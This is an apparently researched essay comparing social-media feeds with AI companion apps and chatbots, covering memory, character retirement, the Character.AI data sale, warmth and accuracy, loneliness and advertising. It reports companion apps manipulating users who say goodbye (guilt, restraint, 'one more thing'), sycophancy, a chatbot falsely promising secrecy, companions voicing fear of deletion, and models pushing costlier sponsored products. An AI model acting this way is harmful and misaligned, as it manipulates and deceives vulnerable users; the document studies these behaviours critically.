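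*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared models with and without several kinds of memory software on 1,700 questions. Memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring remembered details into an unrelated answer. The scores for resisting users' factual errors are a fairer comparison, because a model can agree with an error with or without memory. GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 on this measure without memory, and between 38 and 44 with it.

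Hu and colleagues found two likely reasons. The software often retrieved notes even when none was relevant. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

A relational agent will often have notes about people other than the user. Suppose the agent saves the man's complaint, typed at midnight after the quarrel, as "his sister is selfish". When he asks months later whether to invite her to his wedding, the agent may treat what he wrote in anger as a fact about her. Memory could also make starting a new chat, a simple remedy for delusional spirals, less effective, because notes from the old chat would carry over. These risks are plausible, but Jain, Pulipaka and Hu and their colleagues each measured what models wrote, and none followed users to see whether their relationships or beliefs suffered.

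### Remembering an earlier crisis

Memory can also protect people. Suppose a woman tells an agent on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday asks for help finding a new home for her cat. An agent with a record of Monday's conversation could recognize a possible warning sign in what would otherwise look like an ordinary question about pets. It could then ask how she is and encourage her to contact someone who can help.

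Removing the risks while keeping this benefit is hard. When Pulipaka and colleagues set their software to retrieve only notes that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and irrelevant use of notes fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. A strict filter would probably leave out a note about wanting to die when the user asks about a cat, because the two have little in common.

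Another approach is to keep the notes and change the instructions. In the most promising version they tested, Pulipaka and colleagues told models to judge whether each note was relevant and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. This gave a better balance than telling models to ignore notes unless strictly necessary. Limits on memory, such as the one the European Commission has proposed for minors, would have the same problem unless they included an exception for safety.

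### When a familiar character changes

People complain when a feed changes, and some stop using it, but they can often follow the people they liked to another platform. A new feed can also learn their tastes from a few days of viewing. A user who has spent two years with one AI character may not find that character anywhere else. Losing the character is probably most like the end of a long-running television series or the closure of an online game, though in neither case did a character answer the user personally every night.

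In February 2023 the company behind Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The companions kept their names, faces and histories, but they now rejected advances they had welcomed a few days earlier. Many users described them as cold. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions and found that people who felt their companion was no longer the same one tended to mourn the old one and value the new version less.

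The retirement of GPT-4o had a similar effect on people who had never chosen a companion product. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, brought it back for paying users within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only about 0.1% of users chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. They could keep their saved notes and old conversations, but a different model now wrote the replies, and some of them felt they had lost a friend.

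Sometimes the whole service shuts down. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions media reports of a group of women in China who were distressed when a popular "boyfriend app" suddenly closed in 2023.

A company may have good reasons to change a character. GPT-4o had a record of flattering users, and keeping it available would have preserved that problem as well as users' friendships with it. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025. If those conversations were dangerous, ending them was right, but some teenagers will have lost a character they cared about. Companies can at least give people notice and a chance to say goodbye.

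How the goodbye goes may matter too. In the Kirk trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. These people had known the agent for only a month, so this is weak evidence about longer relationships.

### What happened to Character.AI's users and their chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

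Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that the original offer placed no privacy limits on the buyer. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

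Some users may have expected more privacy because of what the characters told them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The chatbot had no control over what the company did with its records. A feed can also collect sensitive information, but it doesn't encourage people to share it by promising secrecy.

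Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which will move to the buyer. The company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. Under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred, though those of children who gave a false age when they joined could be. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

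The dispute shows why it is hard to treat the two kinds of stored knowledge alike. If a bankrupt video app deleted its user profiles, users would lose little more than good recommendations. Deleting Character.AI's chat histories would protect people's secrets but also erase much of what made a character familiar to them. Users are likely to disagree about which matters more, so it would make sense to ask each of them before their chats move to a new owner.

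## What changes when the system expresses emotion?

Suppose the man tells his companion app that his sister still hasn't phoned. The agent may recognize from this short message that he is hurt. It may reply warmly, for example by writing that her silence must be painful. It may also claim feelings of its own, for example by writing that it has been worrying about him all day. One reply can do all three, but each affects him differently.

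Recognizing an emotion affects the user only through what the agent does next. An agent that detects despair can suggest calling a friend, but a company could use the same information to offer a subscription when someone feels worst. Emotional language can also make an agent's answers worse. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29% when emotional sentences were added. The model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their questions.

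A warm reply can make someone feel heard and less alone, though a warm agent may be less likely to tell them they are wrong. When the agent says it has feelings, it also gives the user someone to look after. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* distinguishes the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, from the caregiving system, which leads them to offer comfort when someone else seems upset. If the agent writes that it will be lonely without the user, a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

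Users can also believe an agent has feelings it never claimed to have. Freire and colleagues therefore separate human-like design, such as emotional language, from the user's belief that the agent has a mind. A company controls the design but can only influence what users believe.

Feeds also carry a lot of emotion, in other people's posts. In 2012 Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock tested whether this emotion spreads (emotional contagion) by hiding some posts from the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The effect was tiny, and words are only a rough guide to mood. The people who wrote the posts did not know who was reading and did not react when a reader closed the app. But an agent directs its apparent emotion at one user and can react when that user tries to leave.

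### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

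To see how apps use that moment, they audited six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the 1,200 replies. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

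It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or accident. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so a character who grabs the user's wrist may come from a romance or thriller role-play. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them.

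The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply, either neutral or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, then rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

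| Tactic | Reply tested (shortened) | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Guilt over neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
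| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics in the experiment kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as 14 times more messages, but that ratio is so high mainly because hardly anyone continued after a neutral goodbye. The hint of "one more thing" kept people an extra 82 seconds on average. That time could become substantial if this happened every evening, but the hint might also stop working once users had heard it a few times.

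### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt right after the reply, then used mediation analysis to see which feelings could explain the extra chatting. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote short complaints and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

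In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, hinting that there was more to say raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and did not detectably change enjoyment. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on an established relationship.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. One person, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST." This resembles the politeness towards computers that Nass and Reeves found in the 1990s.

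The failure to find an effect of guilt is weak evidence about long relationships, because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The Replika users who felt guilty about leaving had grown close to their companions. According to Knox and colleagues, companions sometimes say they are hurt or afraid when faced with deletion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that such displays will hold attached users more strongly, but nobody has tested this.

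Unlike real users, participants in the experiment also said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and people with no particular wish to leave may be easier to keep. A person told there is "one more thing" also has an ordinary reason to wait for it.

The tactics could drive customers away, but that risk doesn't reliably protect users. Needy and coercive replies raised people's wish to quit by 24 and 28 points, and pressure to respond raised it by about 15. Fear of missing out kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their wish to quit. A company that tracked only time spent and wish to quit would therefore drop the clingy replies but keep those that use fear of missing out. Noticing the manipulation may help. A later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceived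 an intent to manipulate.

Milder ways of encouraging use are harder to judge. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended every turn with another question. When one student left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear about his day that night, as a parent might. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, counts even "I'm always here for you" as an uncalled-for way of encouraging use. Such phrases may well bring people back, but classing them with begging someone not to go would require evidence of harm.

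### Training a model to sound warmer

Warm replies don't have to claim feelings, but they may still make an agent less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations more warmly while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

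The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the subject. Training them to be warm raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. For example, most models correctly reject the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response."

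The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did worst with users who were sad or already mistaken, who are also the people most likely to be hurt by a wrong answer. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to do the same from human writing.

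Training a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. All but the smallest of the warm models kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and the warm models refused harmful requests as often as before. A company that ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

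### Evidence that warmth is not to blame

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data caused much of the damage. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies often did at least as much harm as training on the warm ones. One model's trivia score fell from 49% to 35% after training on the original replies, but only to 44% after training on the warm ones.

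This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models held up. The two teams' controls differ. Shi and colleagues' neutral models learned from replies by older versions of ChatGPT, which could have made newer models worse, while the cold models learned from rewritten replies. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage.

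Their test was unlikely to show warmth increasing sycophancy, because all three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any training. Other results depend heavily on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models with personas that varied in agreeableness. Agreeableness clearly increased sycophancy in some models but not in others, and in some models having an explicit persona reduced it.

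Warmth therefore seems to be a real but avoidable risk to accuracy. Applying the 7.4-point figure to today's chatbots would be a mistake, because the most capable model in these experiments was GPT-4o, which has since left ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the warmth training on the leading models of late 2026. Developers of small companion apps may still use methods much like the ones Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

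### Feeling heard

The best case for warm replies comes from research on loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person, YouTube or nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to a chatbot or a person and rose by 5 after doing nothing. It fell by 3 points after YouTube, which was not a significant change, but only 37 people were in that group. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an agent and a platform built around recommended videos, and the agent did at least as well at briefly relieving loneliness.

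A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested what made the difference. All participants used the same model, but its instructions made it a caring companion, a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a simple tool for tasks such as grammar and arithmetic. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not significantly change with the tool. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the tool.

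Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage over the assistant than the companion's perceived conversational skill did. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly correlational because people rated how heard and how lonely they felt in the same survey. The assistant was also stiffer than most real ones, so the experiment probably overstates a companion's advantage over an ordinary chatbot.

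In the longest of these experiments, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for seven days, and their loneliness fell by about 6 points per session on average. The largest drop came on the first day, and the relief did not build up. Loneliness before each session did decline over the week, but it also declined in a control group that only answered questions. These results show that a warm agent can comfort someone in the short term, but a week is too short to show whether that person will be less lonely in a year.

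*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped. People may also offer something that an agent doesn't, since a peer can introduce someone to other friends.

### Could an agent express less emotion and still help?

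Removing displays of need looks like the easiest change. The same paper recommends keeping empathic replies while removing guilt appeals and simulated distress when users leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, also recommends an emotionally nuanced personality that never expresses jealousy, neediness or a sense of abandonment. One question used to measure feeling heard was whether the chatbot put itself in the user's shoes, and an agent can give that impression without claiming to suffer.

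Removing the agent's claims to have feelings would probably preserve most of the comfort, but no trial described here has tested this directly. The caring companion in the loneliness experiments differed from the assistant in its whole manner, and the relationship-seeking setting in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues changed several behaviours. A useful trial would give everyone the same warm agent, except that it would not claim to have feelings when talking to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Some users would miss these claims. For example, a person who enjoys romantic role-play may want the character to say it missed them, even while knowing that it didn't.

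Companies could also give such characters better endings. Knox and colleagues recall the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that upset many children by dying when neglected. Some well-kept Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved away. A companion could tell a departing user about its plans for the evening. The plans would still be fiction, but they would not leave the user feeling responsible.

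Limiting warmth itself is harder, because the same reply may need to comfort someone and correct them. Shi and colleagues tried matching tone to the task, using a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for resisting flattery, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. The table compares this approach with using a warm tone for every task, on the same questions. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

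| Model | Honesty: original, warm, matched tone | Counselling quality: original, warm, matched tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50%, 27%, 42% | 3.47, 3.61, 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31%, 22%, 51% | 3.95, 3.56, 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68%, 55%, 62% | 3.55, 3.64, 3.58 |

Matching the tone made all three models more honest than constant warmth did, with little difference in counselling quality. This is evidence against the idea that warmth is harmless. But when Shi and colleagues matched tone in their larger set of conversations, counselling scores fell well below those of the warm version. Llama scored 3.36 with matched tone and 4.28 with the warm version. A language model gave all of these scores, so they don't measure how a distressed person would feel after reading the replies.

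Matching tone to topic is also not enough when one message needs both kinds of reply. If the man writes that he is miserable and that his sister has never cared about him, he is asking for comfort and stating something that may be false. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

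## Are these different harms, or one business model in two products?

Many critics see AI companions as the next stage of social media. In an interview for TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, the researcher Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero draws a "direct line" from addictive social media to the harms of AI companions, because the same financial incentives seem to drive the design of both. Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) similarly argues that an "attachment economy" is growing out of the "attention economy" the group spent years warning about. Others think this comparison hides what is new, since a feed connects people with one another and an agent doesn't.

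The disagreement matters because each view suggests a different remedy. If the harm comes from how companies earn money, governments could try to change their business models. But if it comes from how an agent treats its user, a company with a better business model could still cause it.

### The case for one business model

A company that depends on repeated use tends to keep whatever brings people back. In a feed this may be political posts, and in an agent it may be flattery or a hint at the end of a chat that there is more to say. Nobody has to intend harm. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the result to pollution because the company keeps the gains from prolonged use, while users, their families and public services deal with the harm.

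Some evidence fits this view. Commercial models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, as their makers competed for users. Flourish, the only audited companion app that did not manipulate users when they tried to leave, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. But one app is weak evidence, and its focus on wellness could also explain the result.

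In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compared generative AI and social media on 21 features. They shared 12, such as recording what users do, learning their preferences and hiding how the software makes decisions. She concluded that, for regulation, the two differ mostly in degree.

Counting features can't settle the question, though, because some matter much more than others. The nine differences include the two features that are probably most important for relational harm, which are whether the product is the user's conversation partner and whether it connects users to each other. Appel was writing about content moderation, where the shared features matter more. She also noted that social media companies relied on advertising while AI companies tended to use subscriptions, a difference that has since narrowed.

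### The case for different harms

Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that for thirty years, people working on online child safety have focused on who is talking to the child, such as a predatory adult or a bully from school. When a child opens a general-purpose AI assistant, there is no such person.

Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed US teenagers who used conversational AI, and nearly half reported at least one harmful experience, a broad category that runs from misinformation to encouragement of self-harm. A parent could not have prevented any of these experiences by blocking every stranger and bully.

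Hinduja treats companion apps as an exception that needs its own safeguards, but his point about the absence of another person applies to them too. ISPR's *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction* (2025) explains that people treat a technology as a social actor when it gives social cues and seems to be a source of communication rather than a channel to other people. Unlike social media sites, which are channels, companions seem to be sources.

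People who stress the continuity often accept this distinction. In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai write that companions are following social media's trajectory, but also that social media makes people crave attention from other people, while companions make them crave it from the technology. Gordon-Tapiero describes a companion as a bubble with only one human in it. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one is mainly explaining why companies build these products and the other how the products affect people.

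### Six points of comparison

| Point | Feed | Relational agent | Kind or degree? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the content | Mostly other people | The agent, in reply to the user | Kind | Strong, since it follows from how the products work |
| What companies optimize | Predicted reactions to posts | Ratings of replies, and sometimes repeat use | Degree | Good for feeds, poor for agents, because few companies publish their methods |
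| Where harm accumulates | Habits, followed accounts and what authors post | Attachment, beliefs and stored notes | Some of each | Moderate for feeds; trials of agents have lasted about a month at most |
| Who else it affects | Authors, classmates and strangers | Mostly people close to the user | Degree | Moderate for feeds, weak for agents |
| What stopping costs | Contact with people who stay | A character that may exist nowhere else | Kind | Experiments for feeds, mostly users' accounts for agents |
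| What might remove the harm | A different ranking, or a group leaving together | Different replies, memory or displays of need | Kind | Small effects for feeds, only short-term effects for agents |

The two products are most alike in what their companies optimize for, since both learn from users' quick reactions. But a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, so if its users like flattery, the supply grows only when authors notice and write more. An agent's developer can train the model to write the flattery itself.

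The products differ more clearly in what users lose by quitting. A student would lose less by leaving TikTok if everyone else at the university left too, but it wouldn't help a departing Replika user if all the other users left, because the user's bond is with the chatbot.

The last row also leaves out a practical problem. A feed can show the newest posts first as a plain alternative, but an agent has no equivalent because every reply has some tone, and a cold tone is as much a choice as a warm one. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the coldest version left more people feeling worse after a goodbye than any other version did.

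Hinduja is right that no other person causes the harm in a chat, but other people, such as the man's sister, can still suffer from it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes harm to the user from social harm, such as isolation and shrinking social networks. Knox and colleagues point out that friends and family pass on influence from hundreds of people we never meet, so a companion's influence could spread in the same way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that some users will give an agent care that they would otherwise give to people. These effects are plausible, but researchers have mostly questioned users and seldom their friends or relatives.

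Both products become more harmful over time, which is why the third row is mixed. Scrolling and confiding can both become habits. However, *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that relational harm tends to go unnoticed because the comfort of a long emotional exchange doesn't feel like a loss. Many people readily say they scroll too much. If people who confide in an agent are less likely to notice a problem, surveys about regret will miss more of the harm from agents than from feeds.

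### Products that mix the two

Many products combine a feed with a relational agent. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) notes that Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI offer companion features inside social media. In October 2025 Meta announced that, in most countries, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the posts and ads they see. A man who tells Meta AI about a family quarrel could then find his feed full of videos about difficult families. He would face both mechanisms, and each could strengthen the other. Removing the agent would leave him with the feed's usual problems, and reordering the feed would not change what the agent told him.

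AI characters can also post in feeds. Meta gave several of its AI characters Instagram and Facebook profiles in 2023, then deleted the last of them in January 2025 after a public backlash. A teenager can compare herself unfavourably with an invented woman's holiday photos much as she would with a real woman's, so comparison can harm her even when no human made the post. If she messages the character and it answers, the relational mechanism can begin as well. In this case the kind of harm depends on whether she gets a reply, and little on who or what made the post.

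In a group chat with an agent, other people can see what it writes. If it writes that the man was right to stop speaking to his sister, his friends might object, which would make it harder for him and the agent to convince each other. But a group chat also brings back the older risk that people will hurt each other. Hinduja reports that Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT after it added chats for up to 20 people, partly because they feared cyberbullying.

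The claim that only agents create one-sided intimacy is hardest to defend in the case of human influencers, whose followers also form parasocial bonds and may grieve if an influencer stops posting. Hinduja himself observes that social media is drifting from social interaction towards parasocial consumption. But an influencer can't reply to a million followers every night. In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, an influencer with about 1.8 million Snapchat followers, released a chatbot that imitated her and charged users $1 a minute. Followers who had become attached to her through a feed could then get replies from the chatbot.

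These cases suggest that it is better to contrast mechanisms than products. One app can combine ranking, comparison and replies, and each can do harm in a different way.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is the best current test of the one-business-model view, because it has brought much of social media's funding model into a product that people confide in. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from the company that week and explained why in a New York Times essay, which ran in India's DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She did not object to all advertising, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She recalled that Facebook once promised users a vote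 on its policies and later dropped the idea.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users. Both could be true, because a company can ignore how long each visit lasts and still try to make people return every day. For a relational agent, whether people return each day may matter more than how long they stay.

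The system that selects ads resembles a feed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. It then runs auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). In effect, OpenAI has placed a recommender system beside the agent. The recommender can use what the agent has drawn out of the user, though it doesn't write the replies. Belli, in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), asks what ads a chatbot will show to someone who reveals a secret they have never told anyone.

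OpenAI's answer is that it should often show no ads, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes checks meant to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. In January, OpenAI said it would not place ads near topics such as health and politics during its test. But *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI accepted some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI's help pages still rule out ads near personal health conversations and on accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Hitzig's prediction therefore looks partly right about the direction of these changes, but OpenAI has kept the protections that matter most for people in distress, at least in its published rules.

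The financial pressure is growing. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue rose from $1 billion in August to $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. An annualized rate isn't directly comparable to a full year's revenue, but the figures suggest that ads still bring in less than a tenth of the company's income.

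Ads inside the replies would be a bigger change. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that the major chatbots currently keep ads visibly separate from replies, and warns that commercial influence on the text would be harder to disclose and audit. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a study in which users often failed to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed ads.

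Models seem to comply when operators steer them toward sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator gently encouraged them to. Users could counter this by adding a short prompt. The best of four such prompts cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open models. That may help someone who is booking a flight, but a person who has just described a divorce is unlikely to think of adding one.

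### Would a subscription remove the incentive?

A flat monthly fee does remove one incentive. An extra hour of chat brings in no more money and costs the company computing power, so it has a reason to prefer short conversations. But it also has a reason to stop people cancelling. If a fixed share of subscribers cancels each month, then on average:

profit per subscriber = (monthly price − monthly running cost) ÷ monthly cancellation rate

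Suppose a companion app charges $10 a month, costs $2 a month to run for each user and loses 10% of its subscribers every month. It earns an average of $8 ÷ 0.10 = $80 per subscriber. The company then makes the character needier, and users become more attached to it. Their longer chats raise the running cost to $3 a month, but only 5% now cancel each month. The company loses money on each extra chat but earns more per subscriber, $7 ÷ 0.05 = $140, because attached users stay longer.

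The numbers are invented. Making an agent more useful would also reduce cancellations, and the company's accounts could look the same in both cases, because people may renew for the benefit or because leaving would hurt too much. Subscriptions give a company less reason to hold someone's attention for another minute but more reason to make its product hard to leave, so they may suit feeds better than agents.

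Companies have reasons besides advertising to want long conversations. Browning (2026) argues that AI developers need fresh conversational data to make companions more engaging, and that long chats supply more of it.

Subscriptions also leave out most users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Paying doesn't always remove ads, since OpenAI planned to show them in its $8-a-month Go tier as well as the free one. Free users can avoid ads by accepting tighter limits on use, which might incidentally protect some people from overuse.

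Hitzig suggests a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work, with the proceeds paying for everyone else's access. This would reduce the need for ads without excluding people who can't pay. But if a company received the money for each active user, it would still have a reason to keep its users active.

### Harm without an engagement target

Relational harm can occur without anyone aiming for engagement. Training on people's ratings can make an agent warmer or more agreeable, even if the developer is a charity that doesn't track usage. The thumbs-up ratings used in the flattering GPT-4o update measured approval rather than time spent, and separation distress rose in the Kirk trial although the researchers weren't selling a product.

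Supporters of the one-business-model view can reply that ratings are just another short-term signal. This seems right, but it changes their claim. The shared cause would then be reliance on people's immediate reactions, whatever the company does with them, and new sources of revenue would not fix it. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same point about feeds with their example of a well-meaning party host.

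The profit motive can still make the problem worse. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, argues that relational behaviour can become manipulative when companies also design a system to maximize engagement. An agent's tendency to please people can be harmful even when it is accidental, but a company that profits from it has less reason to look for the problem or fix it. Brookings lists three harms from AI companions: missing safeguards, addictive design and the replacement of human relationships. Only addictive design clearly depends on a company wanting people to keep using its product. A bad answer in a crisis can come from poor training, and people may prefer an agent to their friends simply because it is always available.

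So one incentive can act through different mechanisms, and removing the incentive may leave a mechanism in place. If Instagram stopped selling ads, students would still compare themselves with their classmates, as they did when Facebook first reached their colleges. Likewise, a ban on chatbot advertising would stop a company from using the man's account of his quarrel to sell ads, but the agent could keep telling him that his sister was to blame. A remedy can also remove a mechanism and leave the incentive. China's three leading AI companies responded to the country's new rule on AI companions by removing custom characters first and leaving their general-purpose assistants alone, according to Just Security. This removes one source of attachment, but the companies still have a reason to keep their users, and many people already confide in the assistants that remain.

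## Which research methods carry over from feeds to relational agents?

Researchers have learned about feeds mainly by watching them from outside, altering them, or paying people to leave them. They can use all three methods to study relational agents too, though they will often learn something different. The central obstacle, according to Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, is that only the user and the provider can see a chat, whereas outsiders can study a feed by collecting the public posts it shows.

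| Method | What carries over | What must change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts that imitate users | Recording what the product does | The account must hold a conversation, ideally for weeks | A scripted account can't become attached |
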